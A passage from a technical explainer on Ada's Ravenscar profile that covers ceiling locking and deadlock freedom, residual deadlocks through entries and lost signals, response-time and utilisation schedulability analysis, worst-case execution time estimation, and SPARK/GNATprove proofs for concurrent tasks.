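So while the logger is inside `Latest`, no task that may call `Latest` can run. The same holds for every task and every protected object, so no task ever waits for another to leave an object. A lock deadlock needs at least two tasks waiting in this way, so it cannot happen. The argument relies on all three of the profile's policies. `Ceiling_Locking` justifies the first and last steps, `Detect_Blocking` enforces the ban on waiting, and `FIFO_Within_Priorities` settles ties between tasks of equal priority.

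For interrupt handlers, the hardware does the same job by holding the interrupt back, as long as the object's ceiling is at least as high as the interrupt's hardware priority. The Ada Rapporteur Group classes a lower ceiling as an error that makes the program's behaviour undefined, because the handler could then interrupt a task halfway through changing the same data.

*On the Dynamic Semantics and the Timing Behavior of Ravenscar Kernels* (Vardanega, Zamorano and de la Puente, 2005) traces this idea, which predates Ravenscar, to the priority ceiling protocol that Goodenough and Sha described in 1988. Ada uses the "immediate" version, in which a task's priority rises as soon as it enters a protected object, whether or not another task needs that object.

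### At most one delay per activation

Priority inversion can still happen under ceiling locking, as when the pressure task waited 0.5 ms for the logger. But lower-priority tasks can delay the pressure task at most once each time it is released.

At most one lower-priority task can delay the pressure task when it becomes ready. If the logger is inside `Latest`, the heater cannot also be inside another object with a ceiling of 15 or more. Whichever task entered first would have kept a priority of at least 15 until it left, so the other, whose own priority is only 5 or 10, could not have got the processor to enter its object. Once the lower-priority task leaves, the pressure task starts, and no lower-priority task can run again until the pressure task finishes or waits.

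The engineer can therefore use the longest delay instead of the sum. If the logger spends up to 0.3 ms inside `Latest` and the heater up to 0.5 ms inside its object, the pressure task's blocking time is 0.5 ms, not 0.8 ms. Vardanega and colleagues also account for the delay caused when the run-time system briefly switches off interrupts while it updates its own data. They show that a task can suffer only one of these two kinds of delay in each activation, and only before it starts running.

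The result depends on the coding templates, in which a task waits once per loop. If the pressure task also waited for a signal halfway through its work, the logger could run during that wait, enter `Latest` again, and delay the pressure task a second time.

### Calls from one protected object to another

A protected procedure may call an operation of a different protected object. The Ada Reference Manual's *Protected Subprograms and Protected Actions* does not count this as waiting, because the second object is always free, as the four-step argument shows.

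Along any chain of nested calls, each ceiling must be at least as high as the one before it. Suppose `Latest.Get` calls an object `Counter` that counts how often tasks read the data, and only the logger reads the data. A programmer might give `Counter` a ceiling of 5, the logger's priority. But the logger runs at priority 15 while it is inside `Latest`, so its call to `Counter` raises `Program_Error`.

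The run-time system raised the exception even though `Counter` was free, because it compares priorities on every call. If it did so only when the object was occupied, the mistake would stay hidden until one task happened to call while another was inside. The standard weakens this protection by allowing a vendor to round all ordinary ceilings up to the highest ordinary priority. This keeps the data safe, but it lengthens delays and can hide a wrong ceiling until the team moves to another compiler.

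A chain of calls must also never return to an object it has already entered. If `Latest.Put` calls `Alarm.Check` and `Alarm.Check` calls `Latest.Get`, the task tries to enter an object it is already using. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual describes this as "really a deadlocking call", although only one task is involved. `Detect_Blocking` makes the call raise an exception. Burns and colleagues explain how a tool can find both mistakes before the program runs, if priorities are constants and the program text identifies the object in every call.

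### What the claim of deadlock freedom covers

Burns and colleagues write that the profile "assures absence of deadlocks" by requiring ceiling locking, and Vardanega and colleagues say the same. Later in their guide, Burns and colleagues claim only that shared resources in protected objects cannot lead to deadlock.

The guide defines deadlock in two ways. Next to the broad claim, it defines deadlock as tasks blocking each other through the ownership of shared resources, and in that sense the claim is true on one processor. A few pages later, it defines deadlock as every process being stuck at some synchronisation mechanism, with none left to release the others. Entries are such a mechanism, and ceiling locking does not affect a task waiting at one.

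The gap is easy to miss because ISO/IEC define a "blocked" task as one waiting for a shared resource that a lower-priority task holds, so a task waiting at an entry is not "blocked", however long it waits. The language standard has the most careful wording. In a note that dates back to Ada 95, the Ada Rapporteur Group guarantees only that, on a single processor, there is no deadlock "involving only protected subprograms". Those are procedures and functions, and the note does not mention entries.

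On one processor, therefore, no task can wait for another to leave a protected object. A task is also forbidden to wait at an entry while it is inside a protected object. So in any deadlock that remains, every task is outside all protected objects and waiting for a signal. This result doesn't cover locks in other software, such as a C library, because ceilings don't apply to them.

### Two tasks that wait for each other for ever

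Suppose the tank gets a circulation pump. Heating still liquid would scorch it, so one engineer makes the heater task wait until the pump has run. Cold liquid is too thick to pump, so another engineer makes the pump task wait until the heater has run.

```ada
protected type Signal (Ceiling : System.Priority)
   with Priority => Ceiling is
   entry Wait;
   procedure Send;
private
   Arrived : Boolean := False;
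end Signal;

protected body Signal is
   entry Wait when Arrived is
   begin
      Arrived := False;
   end Wait;

   procedure Send is
   begin
      Arrived := True;
   end Send;
end Signal;

Flow, Heat : Signal (10);

task Heater with Priority => 10;
task Pump   with Priority => 8;

task body Heater is
begin
   loop
      Flow.Wait;          -- do not heat still liquid
      Run_Heater;
      Heat.Send;
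   end loop;
end Heater;

task body Pump is
begin
   loop
      Heat.Wait;          -- do not pump cold liquid
      Run_Pump;
      Flow.Send;
   end loop;
end Pump;
```

Each protected object has one entry, one possible caller and a plain Boolean barrier. The ceilings are correct, neither task can terminate, and each waits in only one place, as in the recommended templates. The program compiles and no run-time check fails, but both tasks then wait forever on the protected objects, even though no task is executing inside either one.

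The deadline calculation doesn't reveal the problem either, because it gives an upper limit on the time between a task's release and its completion, and a task that is never released cannot miss its deadline. The same problem would occur if the tasks used suspension objects instead of entries.

This deadlock happens in every run, so the first test would expose it. Other deadlocks depend on timing. Suppose the pressure task sends the logger one signal for each of two new records, then waits for an acknowledgement. The logger receives both signals, acknowledges them and writes the records to disk. This works as long as the logger is back at its entry when the next pair arrives. If a slow disk write makes it late, both signals set the same Boolean to true and count as one. The logger then waits for a second signal, which the pressure task has already sent, while the pressure task waits for an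 acknowledgement.

Leftover signals also cause faults, even in published code. Burns and colleagues give an example of a fixed-size buffer. A task that cannot add an item waits on a suspension object called `Non_Full`, then tries once more. The task that removes items sets `Non_Full` after every removal, whether or not anyone is waiting. Suppose the buffer has two places. One task adds A, another removes it, and the first then adds B and C and tries to add D. There is no room for D, but `Non_Full` is still set from the removal of A, so the wait ends at once. The second attempt also fails and the program loses D, despite a comment in the code that this attempt must succeed. Repeating the attempt in a loop would fix the fault.

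### Locks built out of entries

A programmer can also bring the original two-lock deadlock back. The logger may need exclusive use of the disk for several milliseconds and have to wait for the hardware in the middle. It cannot do that inside a protected object, because waiting there is an error. The obvious way round is an object that works as an ordinary lock:

```ada
protected type Lock (Ceiling : System.Priority)
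   with Priority => Ceiling is
   entry Seize;              -- waits until the lock is free
   procedure Release;
private
   Free : Boolean := True;
end Lock;
```

The logger calls `Seize`, uses the disk, and then calls `Release`. Between those calls it is outside the protected object, so it runs at its own priority of 5. Two tasks that seize two such locks in opposite orders can deadlock, as in the first table. The priority inversion in the second table can also happen, because the heater can interrupt the logger while it holds the lock.

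The restriction on queues does not prevent deadlock when only two tasks share each lock, since one holds it and at most one waits. The dining philosophers problem, the best-known textbook deadlock, meets that condition. Philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, each can end up waiting for the right one. *A Pattern-based deadlock-freedom analysis strategy for concurrent systems* (Antonino, Sampaio and Woodcock, 2019) uses this problem as an example. If each fork is a `Lock` and each philosopher a task, the program conforms to Ravenscar for any number of philosophers. The standard solution has one philosopher pick up the forks in the opposite order.

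### Signals whose sender has failed

A task can also wait forever when there is no circular wait. For example, if `Run_Pump` computes an out-of-range array index and the pump task doesn't handle the exception, the pump task ends and the heater task waits for a signal that no remaining task will send.

Burns and colleagues list two other effects of an unhandled exception that are harder to notice. First, a task can leave a protected operation early. If `Send` first did some other work and that work failed, the calling task would leave before setting `Arrived`. It might then handle the exception and carry on as if `Send` had succeeded. Second, the run-time system can silently abandon an interrupt handler. If that happened in `Press`, the button press would never reach the stop task. The fall-back handler for task termination would not run in either case, because no task has ended.

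Ravenscar has no time limits or aborts to end a wait. Once a task calls an entry, it cannot withdraw the call, so a lost signal can leave the task blocked indefinitely, whereas a full Ada program could use a time limit to stop waiting. Burns and colleagues show how to imitate a time limit with an extra task that opens the barrier when the time is up.

Tasks that check a flag in a loop instead of waiting have a similar problem. The profile allows this, and Burns and colleagues mention it as a substitute for a conditional wait. But if the stop task loops until the logger sets a flag, the logger never gets to run and set it.

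### Excluding the remaining deadlocks

The simplest further check is to draw a wait-for graph, with one node per task and an arrow from each waiting task to every task that can send the signal it needs. One graph covers every run of a Ravenscar program if the program text identifies the object in each call.

If the graph has no circle, tasks cannot be waiting for each other, because following the arrows from any waiting task always leads to one that waits only for the clock or an interrupt. The tank's graph has an arrow from the heater to the pump and another back, which shows the mistake.

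A circle in the graph does not prove a deadlock, however. Suppose the engineers decide that the pump may run slowly once on cold liquid, so they make `Arrived` initially true for `Heat`. The graph stays the same, but the pump and the heater now alternate for ever, starting with the pump.

Antonino and colleagues present a similarly one-sided method for concurrent systems in general, which either proves that a system cannot deadlock or gives no answer. If the connections between the system's components contain no circle, checking the components pair by pair is enough for a proof. For circular systems, they supply three patterns of behaviour that prevent deadlock and a way to check automatically that the components follow one. The method avoids searching all the system's states, whose number can grow too fast for any computer. It is not specific to Ada, so an engineer would first have to model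 each task and protected object in its notation.

Model checking, an automatic search through every state that a model of the program can reach, can distinguish the two versions of the pump if the engineer checks the right property. Antonino and colleagues define a deadlock as a state in which all components are stuck. The tank program never reaches such a state, because the clock keeps releasing the pressure task while the heater and pump wait, so a search for total deadlock would miss the fault. The useful check is whether, from every reachable state, each task can eventually run again.

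Both checks assume that a sender reaches the statement that sends the signal. Proving that no task can end on an exception rules out one way this can fail. The assumption can still fail if a task sends only under some condition, such as the temperature exceeding 90 degrees, and that condition never becomes true.

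## How is it shown that every deadline will be met?

Engineers show this by calculation before the program runs. For each task, they calculate the response time R, the longest time that can pass between the task's release and its completion, and compare it with the deadline D. If R is at most D for every task, the set of tasks is schedulable. The methods below assume a single processor.

### Priorities from deadlines

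Response times depend on priorities, so the engineer sets those first. Burns and colleagues describe deadline-monotonic assignment, which gives tasks with shorter deadlines higher priorities. If every task's deadline equals its period, this is called rate-monotonic assignment.

In the tank program, the stop task has the longest period, 100 ms, and the shortest deadline, 5 ms, so ranking by deadline gives it the highest priority. Ranking by period would give it the lowest. In the worst case it would then wait for three runs of the pressure task, two of the heater and one of the logger, and finish 27 ms after the press.

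If any fixed priority assignment meets every deadline, the deadline order does too, provided that no deadline is longer than its task's period. To see why, leaving blocking aside, suppose a task with a 50 ms deadline has the priority directly above one with a 30 ms deadline, and both always finish in time. If the engineer swaps their priorities, the 30 ms task finishes no later than before. The 50 ms task now finishes, at the latest, when both have done their work, which is when the 30 ms task used to finish, and so within 30 ms. Repeating such swaps turns any assignment that meets every deadline into the deadline order, with every deadline still met.

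Engineers may still depart from this priority order. If some task runs for longer than its C, the lowest-priority tasks are the most likely to miss their deadlines, so Burns and colleagues allow a highly critical task to be placed above its rank. They also suggest raising the priority of a task that reads a sensor or moves a valve, because a high-priority task runs at more regular times. Giving tasks the same priority may reduce schedulability somewhat, but it can save memory, since those tasks never interrupt each other and some run-time systems let them share a stack.

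### The utilisation test

Take three tasks called Fast, Middle and Slow, in order of priority. Each has a deadline equal to its period.

| Task | T and D (ms) | C (ms) | C/T | Blocking time B (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Middle | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Slow | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Fast and Slow share a protected object, and Slow spends at most 3 ms inside it at a time. Under ceiling locking, Slow runs at Fast's priority during those 3 ms, so it can delay Middle as well as Fast, even though Middle never uses the object. No task has a lower priority than Slow, so Slow's blocking time is zero.

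The fraction C/T is a task's utilisation, the share of the processor that it needs. The three add up to 0.90. A total above 1 would be hopeless, but a total below 1 is not always enough. For independent tasks with D = T and rate-monotonic priorities, all deadlines are certain to hold if the total utilisation is at most

```text
n × (2^(1/n) − 1)
```

where n is the number of tasks. The bound is 1.00 for one task, 0.83 for two and 0.78 for three. As n grows it approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so a program that uses less than 69 per cent of the processor passes however many tasks it has.

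An example with two tasks shows why the bound is below 1. One task has a period of 100 ms and an execution time of 41 ms, and the other has a period of 141 ms and an execution time of 59 ms. If both start together, the second finishes at 100 ms, just as the first becomes due again. The processor is only 83 per cent busy, yet if either task takes 1 ms more, the second is still unfinished at 100 ms, must wait while the first runs again, and misses its deadline at 141 ms. If the periods were 100 and 200 ms, the two tasks could use the whole processor and still meet their deadlines.

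The bound has to cover the least favourable combination of periods, so many task sets that exceed it still meet every deadline. The test is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since failing it does not prove that a deadline will be missed. Burns and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient", but this appears to be a mistake because they go on to describe a sufficient test.

When tasks share protected objects, the engineer tests each task separately. The sum for the task ranked j covers that task and every task ranked above it, and the bound uses j in place of n. The task's blocking time, B, counts as extra execution once per period, T, so it adds B/T to the sum. The formula in Burns and colleagues' guide adds B without dividing it by T, which can't be right because B is a length of time and the other terms are fractions.

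| Task | Utilisation down to this task | B/T | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Fast and Middle pass, which leaves only Slow in doubt.

### Response-time analysis

A more precise method adds up everything that can delay a given task i:

```text
R_i = C_i + B_i + sum over all higher-priority tasks j of ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ × C_j
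```

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up to a whole number", and the result is the number of times task j can become ready before task i finishes. For example, if Slow needs 57 ms, Fast can become ready three times in that span, because 57/20 rounds up to 3.

R appears on both sides of the equation, so the engineer solves it by repeated substitution, starting with the task's own execution time as the first guess. The engineer puts each guess into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next one. The process stops when a value repeats, in which case that value is the response time, or when a value exceeds the deadline, in which case the task may miss it.

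Fast has no task above it, so its response time is 5 + 3 = 8 ms. Middle needs 12 + 3 = 15 ms, plus 5 ms for one run of Fast, which makes 20 ms. Fast becomes due again at 20 ms, just as Middle finishes, so the value stays at 20. Slow takes a few more rounds:

| Guess for R (ms) | Runs of Fast | Runs of Middle | New R (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2, taking 10 ms | 1, taking 12 ms | 57 |
| 57 | 3, taking 15 ms | 2, taking 24 ms | 74 |
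| 74 | 4, taking 20 ms | 2, taking 24 ms | 79 |
| 79 | 4, taking 20 ms | 2, taking 24 ms | 79 |

The response times are 8, 20 and 79 ms against deadlines of 20, 40 and 100 ms, so this set is schedulable even though it failed the utilisation test.

The equation assumes that all three tasks become ready together, which is the worst moment for Slow. Vardanega and colleagues credit this idea, the critical instant, to Liu and Layland's work of 1973. Slow really would take 79 ms in that case:

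| Time (ms) | Running | Work that Slow has done by the end (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Fast | 0 |
| 5–17 | Middle | 0 |
| 17–20 | Slow | 3 |
| 20–25 | Fast | 3 |
| 25–40 | Slow | 18 |
| 40–45 | Fast | 18 |
| 45–57 | Middle | 18 |
| 57–60 | Slow | 21 |
| 60–65 | Fast | 21 |
| 65–79 | Slow | 35 |

If Fast or Middle runs for less than its C, or becomes ready later than the earliest time its period allows, Slow still finishes no later than this, so one calculation covers every possible run.

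Burns and colleagues describe response-time analysis as necessary and sufficient in most situations. It is exact for Slow, as the table shows, but it can overestimate the response time of tasks that can never become ready together.

### When Fast takes 7 ms

Suppose an engineer extends Fast's code so that it takes 7 ms instead of 5. Total utilisation becomes exactly 1.00, so the processor has just enough time over the long run. Fast and Middle still meet their deadlines, with response times of 10 and 29 ms, but Slow does not. The successive estimates of its response time are 35, 61, 87 and 106 ms, and the last exceeds its 100 ms deadline. By 100 ms, Fast has used 35 ms and Middle 36, which leaves Slow 29 of the 35 ms it needs.

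A utilisation of 1.00 is too high here because of Middle. It uses an average of 30 ms per 100 ms, but it runs at 0, 40 and 80 ms, so it takes 36 ms of this stretch.

A small increase in execution time can also cause a large increase in response time. In the original set, Slow finishes at 79 ms, and both Fast and Middle become due again at 80 ms. Any change that pushes Slow past 80 ms therefore delays it by at least another 17 ms. If only one execution time changes, Fast's can grow to 5.8 ms, Middle's to 13.3 ms or Slow's to 39 ms before Slow can miss its deadline. These are margins of 16, 11 and 11 per cent, so the engineer needs accurate execution times.

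### What the profile does not supply

Ravenscar guarantees several of the things that the equation relies on. The list of tasks and their priorities stay constant, and ceiling locking limits each activation to one blocking delay if the task waits only once per loop. The programmer still has to supply or ensure the following:

- a worst-case execution time for every task;
- a minimum separation between the events that release each sporadic task;
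- a single release event for each task;
- the time that the run-time system itself uses.

#### One release event per task

The equation assumes that Fast delays Middle by at most 5 ms in any stretch of up to 20 ms. That is correct if Fast starts working as soon as the clock releases it. Now suppose that Fast first asks a sensor for a reading and waits up to 12 ms for the answer, as the profile permits.

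In one period the answer takes the full 12 ms, so Fast runs from 12 to 17 ms. In the next, the answer comes at once and Fast runs from 20 to 25 ms. If Middle becomes ready at 12 ms, Fast delays it by 10 ms instead of 5, and it finishes at 34 ms, 22 ms after its release. The calculated maximum was 20 ms, including 3 ms of blocking that did not occur in this run.

Vardanega and colleagues handle a related case, in which a signal from another task releases a sporadic task at irregular times. They call the variation in release time activation jitter, J, and replace R/T inside the rounding brackets with (R + J)/T. With a J of 12 ms for Fast, Middle's response time is 25 ms, which is the 22 ms above plus the 3 ms of blocking. A programmer who wants to keep the templates can split Fast into a cyclic task that requests the reading and an event-triggered task that processes the answer. The event-triggered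 task has its own priority and its own line in the calculation.

#### A minimum separation between events

For an event-triggered task, T is an assumption about the outside world. Suppose Fast responds to pulses from a flow meter whose data sheet specifies at least 20 ms between pulses. If a faulty meter sends one every 15 ms, Slow's values become 35, 62, 84 and 101, and Slow can miss its deadline even though the code has not changed.

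The programmer can enforce the separation with a final `delay until`, as in the stop task. Here, the delay holds Fast back until 20 ms after it began its last response. If pulses arrive at 0, 1 and 15 ms, Fast handles the first at once and sleeps until 20 ms, then runs once for the other two and sleeps until 40 ms. However fast the pulses come, Fast runs for no more than 5 ms out of every 20, so the calculation for Slow remains valid.

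This can delay the response to a pulse from the flow meter. Fast's second release is at 20 ms, and it can take up to 8 ms to finish, so its response to the pulse at 1 ms may end 27 ms after the pulse. Fast still meets its 20 ms deadline, because the calculation measures the deadline from the release. If every pulse needs a response within 20 ms, the engineer has to plan for the faster rate.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the delay adds a second release event to the loop, which normally makes a task harder to analyse. They accept it because the two events always follow one another and the delay guarantees the separation. Fast often wakes twice per pulse, once when the delay ends and once when the next pulse arrives, so the engineer should count the overhead of both wake-ups.

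#### The run-time system's own time

The textbook equation leaves out the time taken to switch between tasks. On a real processor, the run-time system has to mark a task as ready, select it and switch to it. When the task finishes, it joins the queue of tasks waiting for the clock, and the run-time system selects the next task and switches to it. Vardanega and colleagues add the time for the first set of steps to the task's own execution time, and the time for both sets to every activation of a higher-priority task.

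If each group takes 0.1 ms, Slow needs 35.1 ms, each run of Fast takes 5.2 ms and each run of Middle takes 12.2 ms. The total then passes 80 ms, so Fast and Middle each run once more before Slow finishes, and Slow's response time rises from 79 to 97.7 ms. Overheads a tenth as large would add only 0.13 ms, so whether they matter depends on how close the task set is to a jump in response time.

A full calculation also includes the time the clock interrupt takes to run and the possibility that a timer wakes a task slightly late. Each interrupt handler takes time from all the tasks, so the engineer needs a limit on how often the hardware can raise each interrupt.

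The Ada standard requires vendors to document some of these figures. Burns and colleagues note that the list omits the time taken to switch between tasks and to manage the queue for the clock. Both times may grow with the number of tasks, because the run-time system may have to search a longer queue for the right place. A team therefore needs the figures, formulas for working them out, or a way to measure them. Vardanega and colleagues find that a Ravenscar run-time system needs only about ten basic operations, which keeps this work manageable.

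### The York guide's own example

Burns and colleagues end their guide with a complete program of four tasks, and section 7.3 sets up its scheduling analysis.

| Task | Released by | T (ms) | D (ms) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `External_Event_Server` | An interrupt | 5,000 | 100 | 11 |
| `Regular_Producer` | The clock | 1,000 | 500 | 7 |
| `On_Call_Producer` | `Regular_Producer` | 1,000 | 800 | 5 |
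| `Activation_Log_Reader` | `Regular_Producer` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

`Regular_Producer` does a fixed amount of work in each period and hands any excess to `On_Call_Producer`. The interrupt task records each interrupt in a log, which `Activation_Log_Reader` reads on request. Tasks with shorter deadlines get higher priorities, so the interrupt task has the highest priority despite its long period.

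The guide's table leaves the columns for execution time and response time empty. Burns and colleagues explain that the analysis can go ahead once the worst-case execution times and the overheads on the target processor are known. They then show diagrams of the schedule for one particular workload, which help a reader follow the program but don't bound the worst case.

According to comments in the program, the three lower tasks need about 5,001,000, 2,500,500 and 1,250,250 processor cycles. The comments also list the processor's speed as "10 Hz", presumably a misprint for 10 MHz. At 10 MHz the execution times are 500.1, 250.1 and 125.0 ms, so `Regular_Producer` would miss its 500 ms deadline by 0.1 ms even with no other task running. Ignoring the interrupt task, blocking and overheads, the equation gives response times of about 750 ms for `On_Call_Producer` and 875 ms for `Activation_Log_Reader`,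 both within their deadlines.

The 750 ms figure is also an example of an overestimate, because it is based on `On_Call_Producer` and `Regular_Producer` becoming ready together. In the program, `Regular_Producer` completes its main work before it releases `On_Call_Producer`, which therefore needs only about 250 ms from its release.

The example contains another mistake, which the timing calculation would not reveal. The log's protected object has a ceiling of 13 in the table but 3 in the code. The interrupt task has priority 11, so its first attempt to write to the log would raise `Program_Error`. The task's exception handler would then print a message, and the task would end.

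### Where execution times come from

A safe value for C has to cover every input and every path through the code. *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) notes that no automatic method can find the exact value for every program, for example because how many times a loop repeats may be unknown. Automatic analysis can at best provide an upper bound.

Many teams instead run the code with a set of inputs and record the longest time, which is lower than the true maximum unless one of the runs took the slowest path with the hardware in its least favourable state. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) reports that, in practice, engineers of real-time systems usually just measure the worst-case execution time. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (Bielmeier, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes measurement as widely used in development but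 often unable to give reliable predictions from limited data.

Static analysis calculates a bound from the program itself, without running it. LLTA, the open-source tool that Hölscher and colleagues built, shows the usual steps:

1. The tool divides the machine code into blocks that the processor always executes from start to finish, and draws a graph of the possible jumps between them.
2. It finds a limit for every loop. The compiler can often work one out, and the programmer has to write in the rest.
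3. It calculates the cost of each block on a specific chip. Memory makes this difficult. On one of the two chips that LLTA supports, the ESP32-C6, a simple addition takes 1 cycle, but fetching an instruction that is missing from the cache, the chip's small fast memory, costs 347. The tool charges the full 347 cycles unless it can prove that the instruction is in the cache.
4. It searches for the most expensive path. It does not try every path. It treats the number of times the program takes each jump as an unknown, adds the constraints that the graph and the loop limits impose, and lets a mathematical solver find the largest total cost.

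Hölscher and colleagues compared the bounds with measurements for a standard collection of small test programs. The table shows five of the results, in processor cycles.

| Program | Chip | Longest measured run | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jfdctint`, an image transform | ESP32-C6 | 2,288 | 2,590 |
| `matmult`, matrix multiplication | ESP32-C6 | 99,815 | 143,211 |
| `bsort100`, a simple sort | ESP32-C6 | 83,272 | 256,785 |
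| `qsort-exam`, a faster sort | ESP32-C6 | 3,232 | 1,185,475 |
| `select`, finding one ranked item | MSP430 | 944,943,400 | 527,119, marked unsafe |

Every bound that LLTA reported as safe was above the measured time. But each test program ran five times on a single input, so the comparison is limited evidence that the bounds hold for other inputs. The bound for `qsort-exam` is 367 times the measurement. This gap may come partly from an input that was easy to sort and partly from conservative analysis, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

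The last row shows how wrong a bound can be when a tool lacks information. On the MSP430, a small Texas Instruments chip, eight of the programs call library routines that LLTA could not analyse. LLTA marked all eight bounds as unsafe, and five were below the measured time. The bound for `select` was too low by a factor of about 1,800. Without the warnings, an engineer could not have told from the tool's output that these bounds were less reliable than the others.

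Even a bound without a warning depends on the model of the chip. Hölscher and colleagues built their models from measurements, make no claim that they are correct, and warn that an error in a model would affect every bound without being noticed. LLTA also covers only simple processors. For complex ones, the established commercial tool is AbsInt's aiT, which is closed source and, according to Hölscher and colleagues, priced for the certification market. Chips with several cores are harder to analyse because a task's execution time can depend on what the other cores are doing.

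According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program-verification tool of that name, overly conservative estimates of execution time waste processor capacity and raise the cost of a system. In the three-task example, if Fast never takes more than 5 ms but is estimated at 7, the engineer would reject a program that meets all its deadlines. The closest bound in Hölscher and colleagues' comparison was 11 per cent above the measured time, which is about as much as Middle or Slow can grow before a deadline is missed.

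A compromise between the two might be to estimate statistically, from a sample of measured times, how long the rarest and slowest runs take. Bielmeier and colleagues model a program's run as a series of steps between recorded points, where each step has its own distribution of durations. They report that the method estimated extreme times accurately on real-time Linux systems, even from short observations.

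*Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) reached a less encouraging result with a different statistical method. The study timed a scan matcher based on the normal distributions transform (NDT), which estimates a position by lining up a laser scan with a map. It took 1,000 timings per session and fitted a standard model of extreme values to the slowest 5 per cent. Successive timings had correlations of up to 0.58, and for one of the three sets of sessions the fitted curves had no upper limit. The study rejected all these models as a basis for extrapolation and presents their output only as a diagnostic.

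## What else can be proved about a Ravenscar program?

Response-time analysis can show that the heater task always finishes in time, but not that it computes the right temperature or that it never divides by zero and ends on an exception. Engineers have long had tools that prove such properties of single-threaded programs from the program text. With modest changes, these tools can also analyse a Ravenscar program, because it has a fixed list of tasks and protected objects. They can rule out most of the run-time errors that the profile leaves to the programmer. Properties that depend on the order of events need another method, model checking.

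### One task at a time

The best-developed tools of this kind for Ada belong to SPARK, a subset of the language designed for mathematical proof. Its current tool, GNATprove, uses flow analysis to trace which variables each piece of code reads and writes. For proof, it turns each possible failure into a logical formula, called a verification condition, and passes it to automatic theorem provers. For the statement `Average := Total / Count`, the condition is that `Count` is never zero when the program reaches that statement.

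Reasoning about sequential code assumes that a variable keeps its value until the code changes it. In a concurrent program, another task may change it first. Burns and colleagues therefore propose analysing each task and interrupt handler as a separate sequential program and treating all shared data as volatile, meaning that its value may change at any moment, like the reading of an external sensor.

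Suppose that the heater's target temperature is a shared atomic variable, which holds a whole number from 0 to 100, and that `Run_Heater` accepts at most 90:

```ada
Target := 80;
Wanted := Target;            -- could be anything from 0 to 100
if Wanted <= 90 then
   Run_Heater (Wanted);      -- safe: no other task can change Wanted
end if;
```

The tool cannot prove that `Wanted` is 80 after the second line, because another task might have set `Target` to 95 in between. The test is therefore necessary. Testing `Target` and then passing `Target` to `Run_Heater` would not be enough, because the two reads could return different values. Once the value is in a local variable, ordinary sequential reasoning applies again.

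The method cannot prove some true facts. If no other task ever writes to `Target`, then `Wanted` is always 80 and the test is unnecessary, but an analysis that treats all shared data as volatile cannot prove this. It also cannot relate two protected objects, for example by showing that the logger never writes more records than the pressure task has produced.

After analysing every task, a tool can combine the results into one map of how information flows through the program. An engineer could then state that the shutdown must not depend on anything the logger writes, and the tool would check this across all the tasks. Burns and colleagues expect such checks to be as reliable as those on a sequential program, but point out that they do not cover timing or order. The checks also need the fixed list of tasks, because they prove nothing if the map omits one.

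### From SPARK without tasks to SPARK with Ravenscar

The first version of SPARK excluded concurrency. Dobbing, of Praxis High Integrity Systems, explained in a tutorial that weaknesses in Ada's tasking model made it incompatible with SPARK's aims. Ravenscar removed enough of these weaknesses for SPARK to allow tasks, in an extension called RavenSPARK, and for the Examiner, SPARK's tool at the time, to analyse concurrent programs. *An engineering process for the verification of real-time systems* (Burns and Lin, 2006) combined SPARK and the Ravenscar restrictions with model checking of the design and response-time analysis of the finished code.

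GNATprove continues this work. According to AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization*, a chapter of the SPARK reference manual, SPARK allows tasks and protected objects only under Ravenscar or the looser Jorvik profile. The chapter also traces the current `Part_Of` feature back to RavenSPARK. A programmer can use `Part_Of` to declare that an ordinary variable belongs to one protected object, and GNATprove then treats the variable as private data of that object. `Part_Of` can also assign a variable to a single task.

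### A counter shared by four tasks

AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile*, part of the SPARK user's guide, develops an example in which several tasks count new bank accounts. The code below condenses its first version:

```ada
Num_Accounts : Natural := 0;              -- ordinary shared variable

task type Account_Management;

task body Account_Management is
begin
   loop
      Num_Accounts := Num_Accounts + 1;   -- read, add one, write back
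   end loop;
end Account_Management;

Special : Account_Management;                    -- one task
Others_3 : array (1 .. 3) of Account_Management; -- three more
```

A Ravenscar compiler accepts this program, but GNATprove reports a high-severity message, "possible data race when accessing variable", and lists the task objects that access the counter. A data race occurs when two tasks access the same variable without protection and at least one of them writes to it. A second message, of medium severity, warns that the addition may overflow. This is also correct, because the loop never stops and a 32-bit integer has a maximum value.

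The guide then repairs the program in stages, and each stage leaves a different fault:

| Version | GNATprove's finding | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the counter `Atomic` | Rejects the addition, because SPARK forbids reading a volatile variable inside a larger expression | The program is not legal SPARK |
| Copy the counter to `Tmp`, then store `Tmp + 1` | No data race | Two tasks copy the same value, and one increment disappears |
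| Put the counter in a protected object with an `Incr` procedure, and read it first to check the limit of 100 | No data race | Several tasks read 99, and all of them then increment |
| Make `Incr` an entry that opens only while there is room | No data race | Only one task may call the entry |

The second version has no data race, as GNATprove correctly reports, but it still counts wrongly. GNATprove can detect this error only if somebody specifies, in a form it can check, that each pass through the loop should add exactly one.

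The guide presents the last version as the full solution, and with a single calling task it is. With the four tasks above, GNATprove would object to the second caller. A protected procedure that tests the limit and increments in one operation would suit any number of tasks:

```ada
procedure Try_Incr (Done : out Boolean) is
begin
   Done := Count < Max_Accounts;
   if Done then
      Count := Count + 1;
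   end if;
end Try_Incr;
```

No other task can act between the test and the increment. The caller has to decide what to do when `Done` is false, whereas a caller of the entry waits.

### The errors a tool can exclude

Burns and colleagues list an extra coding constraint for each kind of concurrency error that a tool is to exclude before the program runs. GNATprove enforces much the same constraints:

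| Error | Constraint on the program | GNATprove's method |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected sharing | Only one task, or the operations of one protected object, may use each ordinary variable | Flow analysis |
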